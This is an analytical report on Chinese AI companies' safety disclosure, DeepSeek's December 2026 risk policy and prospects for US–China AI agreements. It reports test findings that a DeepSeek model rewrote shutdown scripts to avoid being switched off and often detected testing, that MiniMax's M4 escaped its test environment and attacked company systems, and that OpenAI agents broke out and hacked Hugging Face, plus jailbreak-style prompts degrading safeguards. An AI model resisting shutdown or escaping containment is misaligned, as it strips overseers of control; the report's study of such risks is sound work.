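Outside tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, had mixed results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model's safeguards let it help write programs that exploit software flaws, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI belongs to the department that put Zhipu on the Entity List, so a sceptical reader may discount its criticisms, but this also makes its favourable finding more credible.

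MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public release of M4, its new flagship model, and said it would offer them only to a limited number of compliant research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax reported that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax strengthened its defences as a result.

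The company tested for a dangerous ability, found it and limited who could use it, which is close to what companies commit to in the Seoul text. However, the account is MiniMax's own, as relayed by a party newspaper, and safety may not have been the only motive. China's proposed export rules would apply from 2 trillion parameters, and M4 has 2.7 trillion. The rules would also restrict technology for finding software flaws. A company expecting them would have had reason to keep such abilities inside China anyway.

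### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models

SemiAnalysis tried to measure disclosure across the Chinese industry. It reviewed 857 models that nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. A general statement that a company tests its models would not have been enough. China Economic Review gives the findings, citing Reuters:

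| Finding | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining thirteen presumably had some disclosure that SemiAnalysis could not match to a result. Of the 31 models with a result, 22 had no result available at launch, when users deciding whether to adopt the model would most have needed it.

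The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the companies look worse than a count of their main models would. The count averages about 95 models per company in under six years, so it must include many small versions and updates. If each size of a model counts separately, a developer that releases five sizes and publishes test results only for the largest scores 20 percent, even though it tested the version most likely to be dangerous. The count also starts three years before the Seoul summit, in 2021, when hardly any developer in any country published tests for severe risks. Because it covers only Chinese companies, it can't show whether they disclose less than American or European ones.

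The companies could also have tested models without telling anyone. Some testing certainly took place, at least for the CAC's security assessments, which mostly concern content. CAICT also runs safety tests, and in July 2025 it released evaluations of fifteen models from three companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Some of its tests have found high risks, but CAICT usually doesn't name the models. SemiAnalysis's method would miss these anonymous results because nobody could match them to a release.

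DeepSeek may have kept a more relevant test private. According to DIGITIMES, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources saying that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese companies stay discreet because the authorities are watchful about AI's dangers and bad news could damage market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, said that American developers, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to help them raise money.

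If those experts are right, the state discourages disclosure without forbidding it. A company that reports a dangerous ability draws its regulator's attention, when it could usually have said nothing without getting a complaint.

Seven of the nine companies never signed the Seoul Commitments, which call for public reporting on how a company carries out its promises but do not require a published test result for every model. A low count therefore does not by itself show that any company broke them. The count is more relevant to the domestic AIIA Commitments, in which most of the nine promised to disclose each model's limits and their own safety measures. Disclosing nothing about a model released after December 2024 is hard to reconcile with that promise.

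### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades based on what they have disclosed. The Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collects this evidence for each indicator. The Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for instance, records which risks a developer tested for, which benchmarks it used and whether it ran the final tests on the version it released.

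The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, three of them Chinese. Zhipu and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba's cloud business got a D minus. All three were in a lower tier with Meta and xAI, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the index, companies in this tier had major gaps in disclosing risk assessments, in the completeness of their safety frameworks and in governance, such as whistleblower policies, though some had recently taken promising steps.

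The leaders did not do especially well either, since the best grade was a C plus. The index criticised Anthropic for leaving out a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Signing the Seoul Commitments did not separate the good performers from the bad. Zhipu, Meta and xAI, which had signed, were in the same tier as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not. The grades depend on what a company makes public, so a company that tested carefully in private would still score badly. SemiAnalysis's count has the same limitation. The grades also predate GLM-5.3's staged release and DeepSeek's policy.

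### Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek

In late November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, published the kind of outside evaluation that counts towards these grades. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia says that it agreed its fee in advance, that the fee did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

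The testers ran the model through an API, with and without guardrails, which are extra filters that a provider can put around a model. They compared it with the April version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI.

In the best-known result, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without DeepSeek's filters, so the higher figure is more relevant for an open-weight release.

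Neither percentage predicts how often this would happen in ordinary use. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a test, including on the shutdown benchmark, and Concordia warns readers to interpret these results with care. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual or treat the script as part of a puzzle. Still, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a similar finding a month earlier from a Chinese safety group, whose tests showed that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

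Concordia's other findings were less alarming. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target without help. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and could help with problems in laboratory work. It showed limited ability to copy or improve itself. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight models and the best closed ones.

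Its defences were weaker. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

The Seoul text asks companies to assess risks before deployment, but Concordia's results came out about three months after the release of the version they describe. Tencent, which hasn't signed either, came closer to that in November, when it worked with the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI to test its Hy4 model before release, as Stan reports.

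### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December, about a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek posted a summary of its risk management policy on its website. DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing the systemic risks of its own models, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). A policy of this kind takes time to write, so the shutdown result probably didn't prompt it.

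DeepSeek names four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. The second test matters because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

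DeepSeek approves hosted services and open weights separately, because it can filter requests only on its own servers. A model approved for its app therefore doesn't automatically qualify for download. Before publishing any model's weights, the company must test the model without the server's guardrails.

DeepSeek then places the model in a tier for each risk area, using other companies' models as reference points:

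| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Also analyse the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce it and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Also document a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

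DeepSeek can rate a model L1 for chemistry and L3 for hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company doesn't use an overall ranking, which could hide one dangerous strength behind average results elsewhere. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

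The new ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts. Some members will therefore work in departments that want the model released. One protection against this, reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), is that the teams evaluating a model must be independent of those managing its release.

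The committee may also meet a domestic requirement. China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science require such committees to have at least seven members, and the trial rules of April 2026 deal specifically with AI. DeepSeek may have needed the committee anyway and given it the added job of approving releases.

### Tiers that move with the competition

Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a model's tier can change even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose, to use invented scores, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the leading closed models score 80. DeepSeek's new model scores 70, which puts it in L2, so it needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval in that area.

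Withholding DeepSeek's model would protect few people, because an attacker could already download the competitor's stronger one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The strongest freely available model could then become more dangerous with each release, without any company making a decision it considers reckless.

In Concordia's tests, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area, so it would probably be in L1 for all of them, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis. The shutdown result would matter only in the ordinary safety assessment, where DeepSeek looks at what a model tends to do. The published accounts of the policy don't give a rate of shutdown resistance at which a model would fail.

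It is equally hard to tell exactly where the red lines are. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Two careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficient margin, and outsiders might see only the decision.

### Where the policy's ideas come from

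DeepSeek's four risks are nearly the same as the four in the EU code, except that the code also names radiological and nuclear harm. DeepSeek's policy also uses similar terms to the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the policy addresses systemic risks from models' "high-impact" dual-use capabilities. DeepSeek had also published training-data summaries for the EU by then. Its lawyers probably had European law in mind, though DeepSeek is not known to have said so.

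ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy uses red-line categories from a Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is separate from the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee issues. The first version of the Frontier framework, from 2025, proposed that developers set "red lines" for intolerable risks and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. A red line serves much the same purpose as a threshold in the Seoul Commitments.

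DeepSeek takes only the categories of danger from that framework. It still decides for itself how close a model may come to a danger threshold.

Concordia therefore helped to write the standard that DeepSeek refers to, and DeepSeek paid it to test a model. Such an evaluator could be reluctant to embarrass a company that had adopted its ideas, although Concordia's decision to publish the shutdown result suggests otherwise. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, who praised the Seoul Commitments in 2024, co-wrote the evaluation. The ideas behind the Seoul pledge seem to have reached DeepSeek partly through Chinese experts, without the company dealing with the British or South Korean governments.

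### Substance without a signature

DeepSeek's policy covers most of the main subjects in the Seoul text:

| Seoul Commitments | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life | Covers the whole life cycle |
| Set thresholds and explain them | Sets tiers and red lines, but gives no fixed limits |
| Don't develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold | Don't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
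| Assign responsibility inside the company | Ethics committee and independent evaluation teams |
| Report publicly on progress | Published summary, and a statement in each future model card |
| Explain what part outsiders play | May invite outside experts |

The largest difference, in the third row, is that Seoul signatories also promise to stop developing a model if they can't make it safe enough, whereas DeepSeek's reported conditions concern release. A dangerous unreleased model can still be stolen, or cause harm if its developers lose control of it.

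A company can adopt much of an international pledge without signing it. This weakens the argument that Chinese developers stay off the Seoul list because they reject the commitments. It also suggests that officials tolerate a Chinese company publishing red lines for catastrophic risks, at least in its own name. No report indicates that any agency ordered or approved the policy.

But DeepSeek answers mainly to itself for keeping its promise, because it wrote the text and can change it. Seoul signatories may change their approach too, but they have promised to explain why in public. A shared text also makes it easier to compare companies. METR could count who had published a framework because all twenty signatories had promised to publish one, while no other company has promised to follow DeepSeek's L2. The one shared safety pledge of this kind that DeepSeek is known to have signed, the AIIA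 Commitments, doesn't require it to withhold a dangerous model. The EU can impose duties on DeepSeek under the AI Act, but it would be enforcing its own law, not DeepSeek's policy.

Signing a commitment without publishing a safety framework is not obviously better than not signing. Zhipu promised to publish its thresholds but has not done so. DeepSeek made no promises to foreign governments, but it has told the public more than Zhipu has about how it decides whether to release a model.

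刘 doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety and commercial interests conflict. DeepSeek's next open-weight release will offer some evidence. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek has to state in the model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model.

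## Whether agreements between governments could bind Chinese companies

A government that can stop a company from signing a pledge can presumably also make it keep one. If China agreed with other governments to limit frontier AI, it could order DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to observe the limits, even though none of the three signed the Seoul Commitments. Foreign governments would then need only the Chinese government's signature, instead of signatures from nine companies.

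This only works if four things are true:

- Beijing wants such an agreement.
- It turns the agreement into orders that apply to companies.
- Local governments and companies obey the orders.
- Other countries can check that they do.

Beijing's ability to issue the orders is the easiest of these to establish, and outside checking is the hardest.

### From an agreement to an order

An agreement between governments binds the governments, not companies. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but this placed no obligations on Chinese companies. For an agreement to bind them, Chinese officials would normally have to write its terms into a law, a regulation or the conditions of a licence.

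Chinese regulators could apply an international agreement to companies through existing and proposed approval processes. Suppose China and the United States agreed that no developer should release a model that gives a novice serious help in making a pathogen. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could add a test for this to the security assessment that a chatbot must pass before launch. The commerce ministry could make passing the same test a condition of the licences that its draft export rules would require.

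Chinese regulators would need new powers to enforce a limit on training. The 2023 chatbot rules don't cover research and development, so a developer can train a dangerous model privately without involving the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

An agreement could also remove some of the legal risks a company faces when it shares safety information on its own. Several Chinese laws let data, secrets or restricted technology go abroad only with official approval, which a single company may be afraid to request. A government that had agreed to joint testing could give that approval to every developer at once. The rule against giving foreigners details of unrepaired software flaws has no approval procedure, so officials would have to change the rule to allow such sharing.

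### What Chinese leaders have asked for

Chinese leaders have called for international AI rules for years. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That October, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. In July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. These statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China would cooperate.

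The same speech by Xi contained conditions. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). Both phrases are standard Chinese criticisms of American export controls. Beijing would probably want relief from those controls as part of any serious bargain, but Washington has been tightening them. In the week that Xi and Trump met in November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

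None of the Chinese statements commits the government to specific limits on its companies. Singer and colleagues judged in 2025 that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was using AI for economic growth. A government with that priority might be willing to sign a general agreement but resist one that could delay DeepSeek's next model.

### The response to Amodei's pacing proposal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", in which developers everywhere would slow their work on the most advanced models. He said this would require China's cooperation. He also said democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, and he continued to support chip export controls.

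In reply, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on interviews by The Guardian. The ministry criticised the spirit of the proposal but did not say, in the quoted remarks, whether China would accept slower development on other terms. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, a flat refusal often attributed to Beijing itself. He pointed out that China had spent years closing the gap with American models.

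His explanation is convincing even without inside knowledge. If everyone slows down together, whoever is behind stays behind, and Amodei had said openly that he wanted China to stay behind. A Chinese official could believe AI was dangerous and still reject that offer.

The two sides were closer on the dangers. The researcher Gabriel Wagner noted that the new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published that month, covered some of Amodei's worries, including AI that improves itself. He saw "more common ground than people might assume". None of the people quoted works for a Chinese developer, so the article doesn't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba thought of the idea.

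### The UN and WAICO

China prefers to discuss AI rules at the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the new US–China dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the US, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

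China has also founded its own organisation for AI cooperation. In June 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join the planned body, while the G7 was discussing which "trusted partners" should get access to leading American models (Stan 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

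Companies have no publicly known role in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation whose founding members are states. Its summary of the agreement lists aims such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but does not mention company members, safety thresholds, inspections or penalties. Companies could still take part later through committees or projects. There is a precedent in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that lets companies join its technical work as members but not vote on treaties.

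Chinese companies have welcomed the general policy. Xu Li, the head of SenseTime, told Global Times that Xi's July speech had "deeply inspired" him. A Chinese chief executive has little freedom to say otherwise to a party newspaper, and Xu made no promise about safety in his remarks.

China could eventually accept limits on its developers through WAICO, since the organisation is based in Shanghai and Beijing helped write its rules. But the United States isn't among the founders that Xinhua names, so Chinese officials would have to restrain their own companies through an organisation with no authority over those companies' main competitors.

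### CnAISDA and the network of safety institutes

The British, American and several other governments have set up AI safety institutes, which study dangerous capabilities and, in some countries, test companies' models. An international network of these institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It grew out of the Seoul summit's leaders' session, to which the hosts had not invited China.

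China wasn't a founding member and isn't publicly known to have joined since. It had no obvious body to represent it at the time, because CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes, didn't launch until February 2025.

CnAISDA would be an awkward partner for joint testing. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it was set up to test models itself, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. It has no publicly known power to make a company hand over a model.

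CnAISDA members CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have all tested models, including for risks such as helping users make dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CAICT also belongs to MIIT, which has real power over companies. If the network wanted Chinese test results, it might be more likely to get them by agreeing on methods with CAICT than by admitting CnAISDA as a member.

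### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), China rejected American proposals there for limits on AI in nuclear forces. But six months later, in Lima, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed.

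Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new government dialogue on AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry led its side of the earlier talks in Geneva, but its commerce ministry announced the 2026 session. The commerce ministry also registers technology exports, so its involvement brings the talks closer to officials who can give companies orders.

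Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the arrangement on incidents. The official Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), deals with AI in item seven of eight, between drug enforcement and a loan of two giant pandas. The item has three parts:

- The countries establish an AI Dialogue, in which they will discuss the technology's risks and benefits.
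- They plan the next exchange for November 2026.
- They also agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The American version is almost identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets the next exchange "by November 2026" and replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

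Neither version of the AI provisions requires companies to do anything, such as report an incident, test a model or delay a release, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

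An agreement between governments to warn each other about AI incidents would involve companies indirectly, because governments usually learn of such incidents from developers or victims. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had built broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. If a Chinese developer's agents did the same to an American company, Chinese officials would need to hear from the developer before they could warn Washington. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. That requirement might cover a break-in, but it probably wouldn't cover a model that resisted shutdown in a laboratory test.

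The dialogue could come to affect companies more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments adopted the same tests, each could require its own developers to run them.

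Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a separate military agreement. Neither report describes a session of the AI dialogue, and a rule about armed forces wouldn't apply to consumer products such as DeepSeek's chatbot.

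### Would local governments and companies obey?

Large Chinese technology companies usually comply when Beijing gives a clear public order. In 2021 regulators limited children to about three hours of online games a week, and Tencent, the biggest publisher, enforced the limit with identity checks and face scans. China has only about a dozen frontier developers, all well known to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so officials could monitor them more easily than companies in most industries.

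Local governments are less reliable enforcers. The latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main part of China's development strategy, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International. A city that had invested in a developer would lose money and prestige if an international agreement held back the developer's best model. Its officials might interpret the rules leniently or warn the company before an inspection.

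China's record under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how an agreement between governments can fail to bind companies. China had to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of an unexpected global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Factories there were apparently still making or using the gas years after Beijing had outlawed it. The authorities then tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back.

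The case gives some support to both sides. Beijing had signed a binding treaty and passed the necessary rules, and companies still broke them for years. But once foreigners produced evidence, the central government stopped most of the cheating. Small foam factories are also much easier to hide than a company training one of the world's best models.

Bitcoin mining is closer to AI because it also needs many computers and a lot of electricity. China banned it in 2021, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that by early 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was again happening there, much of it presumably in secret. But miners can scatter their machines, whereas a large training run generally needs thousands of chips working closely together.

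### How outsiders could check

State control helps a government enforce an agreement it wants to keep, but it also helps a government cheat. If Beijing secretly told a developer to ignore a limit, the developer would have little choice, and no Chinese newspaper could safely report it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. A foreign government would therefore want evidence that didn't depend on the word of Chinese officials.

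How much of that evidence it could get depends on what the agreement limits:

| Limit | How foreigners could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of dangerous weights | Download the weights and test them | They find out only after the release |
| Testing before release | Repeat the tests through an API | The company could supply a different version |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Compare the reports with evidence from victims | Incidents inside a laboratory may leave no trace abroad |
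| A cap on the size of training runs | Count chips, inspect data centres and check training records | China makes its own chips, and better methods need fewer |

A ban on publishing dangerous weights would be the easiest to check, because foreigners can already test any open-weight model without Chinese permission. It would also cover a risk that matters especially with Chinese models, but by the time anyone found a violation, it would be too late to undo it.

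A cap on training, which Amodei's pacing might require, would be far harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would log the whole training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots against the log. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips were, or a developer could train a second model on undeclared ones. American sales records used to give Washington a rough starting point for counting China's advanced chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, so those records will become less useful.

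China-US Focus wrote of the 2024 talks that a formal AI treaty was unlikely in the near future and that even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce. Inspections would also require a lot of trust. Before the September summit, some Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Officials who believe that will suspect that foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres are there to learn how Chinese models work.

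### The United States and its own companies

The American government also puts pressure on its AI developers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licence requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

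A broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended. It consists of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

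Much of the American approach resembles Beijing's. Both governments use powers that lawmakers created for other purposes, and both make requests that are risky for companies to refuse. The American government can be secretive too. In early November it was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. An American developer that calls its cooperation voluntary may have had little more choice than a Chinese company that signs a CAICT pledge.

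The comparison fails when companies disagree with their government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU Code of Practice although the Trump administration objected to it. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance". Trump had recently called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just called for AI development to be paced worldwide, addressed the same Security Council meeting.

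A Chinese founder who contradicted Xi so openly would take a much greater risk. When Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, within two weeks. American executives also don't need official approval to go abroad, and can challenge a government order in courts that sometimes rule against the president.

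This independence would make it harder for Washington to carry out an agreement. The accord is voluntary, and a future president could abandon it and the talks with China, as happened with the Geneva channel. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the American government can get American companies to comply.

A US-China agreement would also need a willing American government. Trump said after the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi risked little by doing so, since Trump's position meant that nobody was about to ask China to limit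 its own companies.
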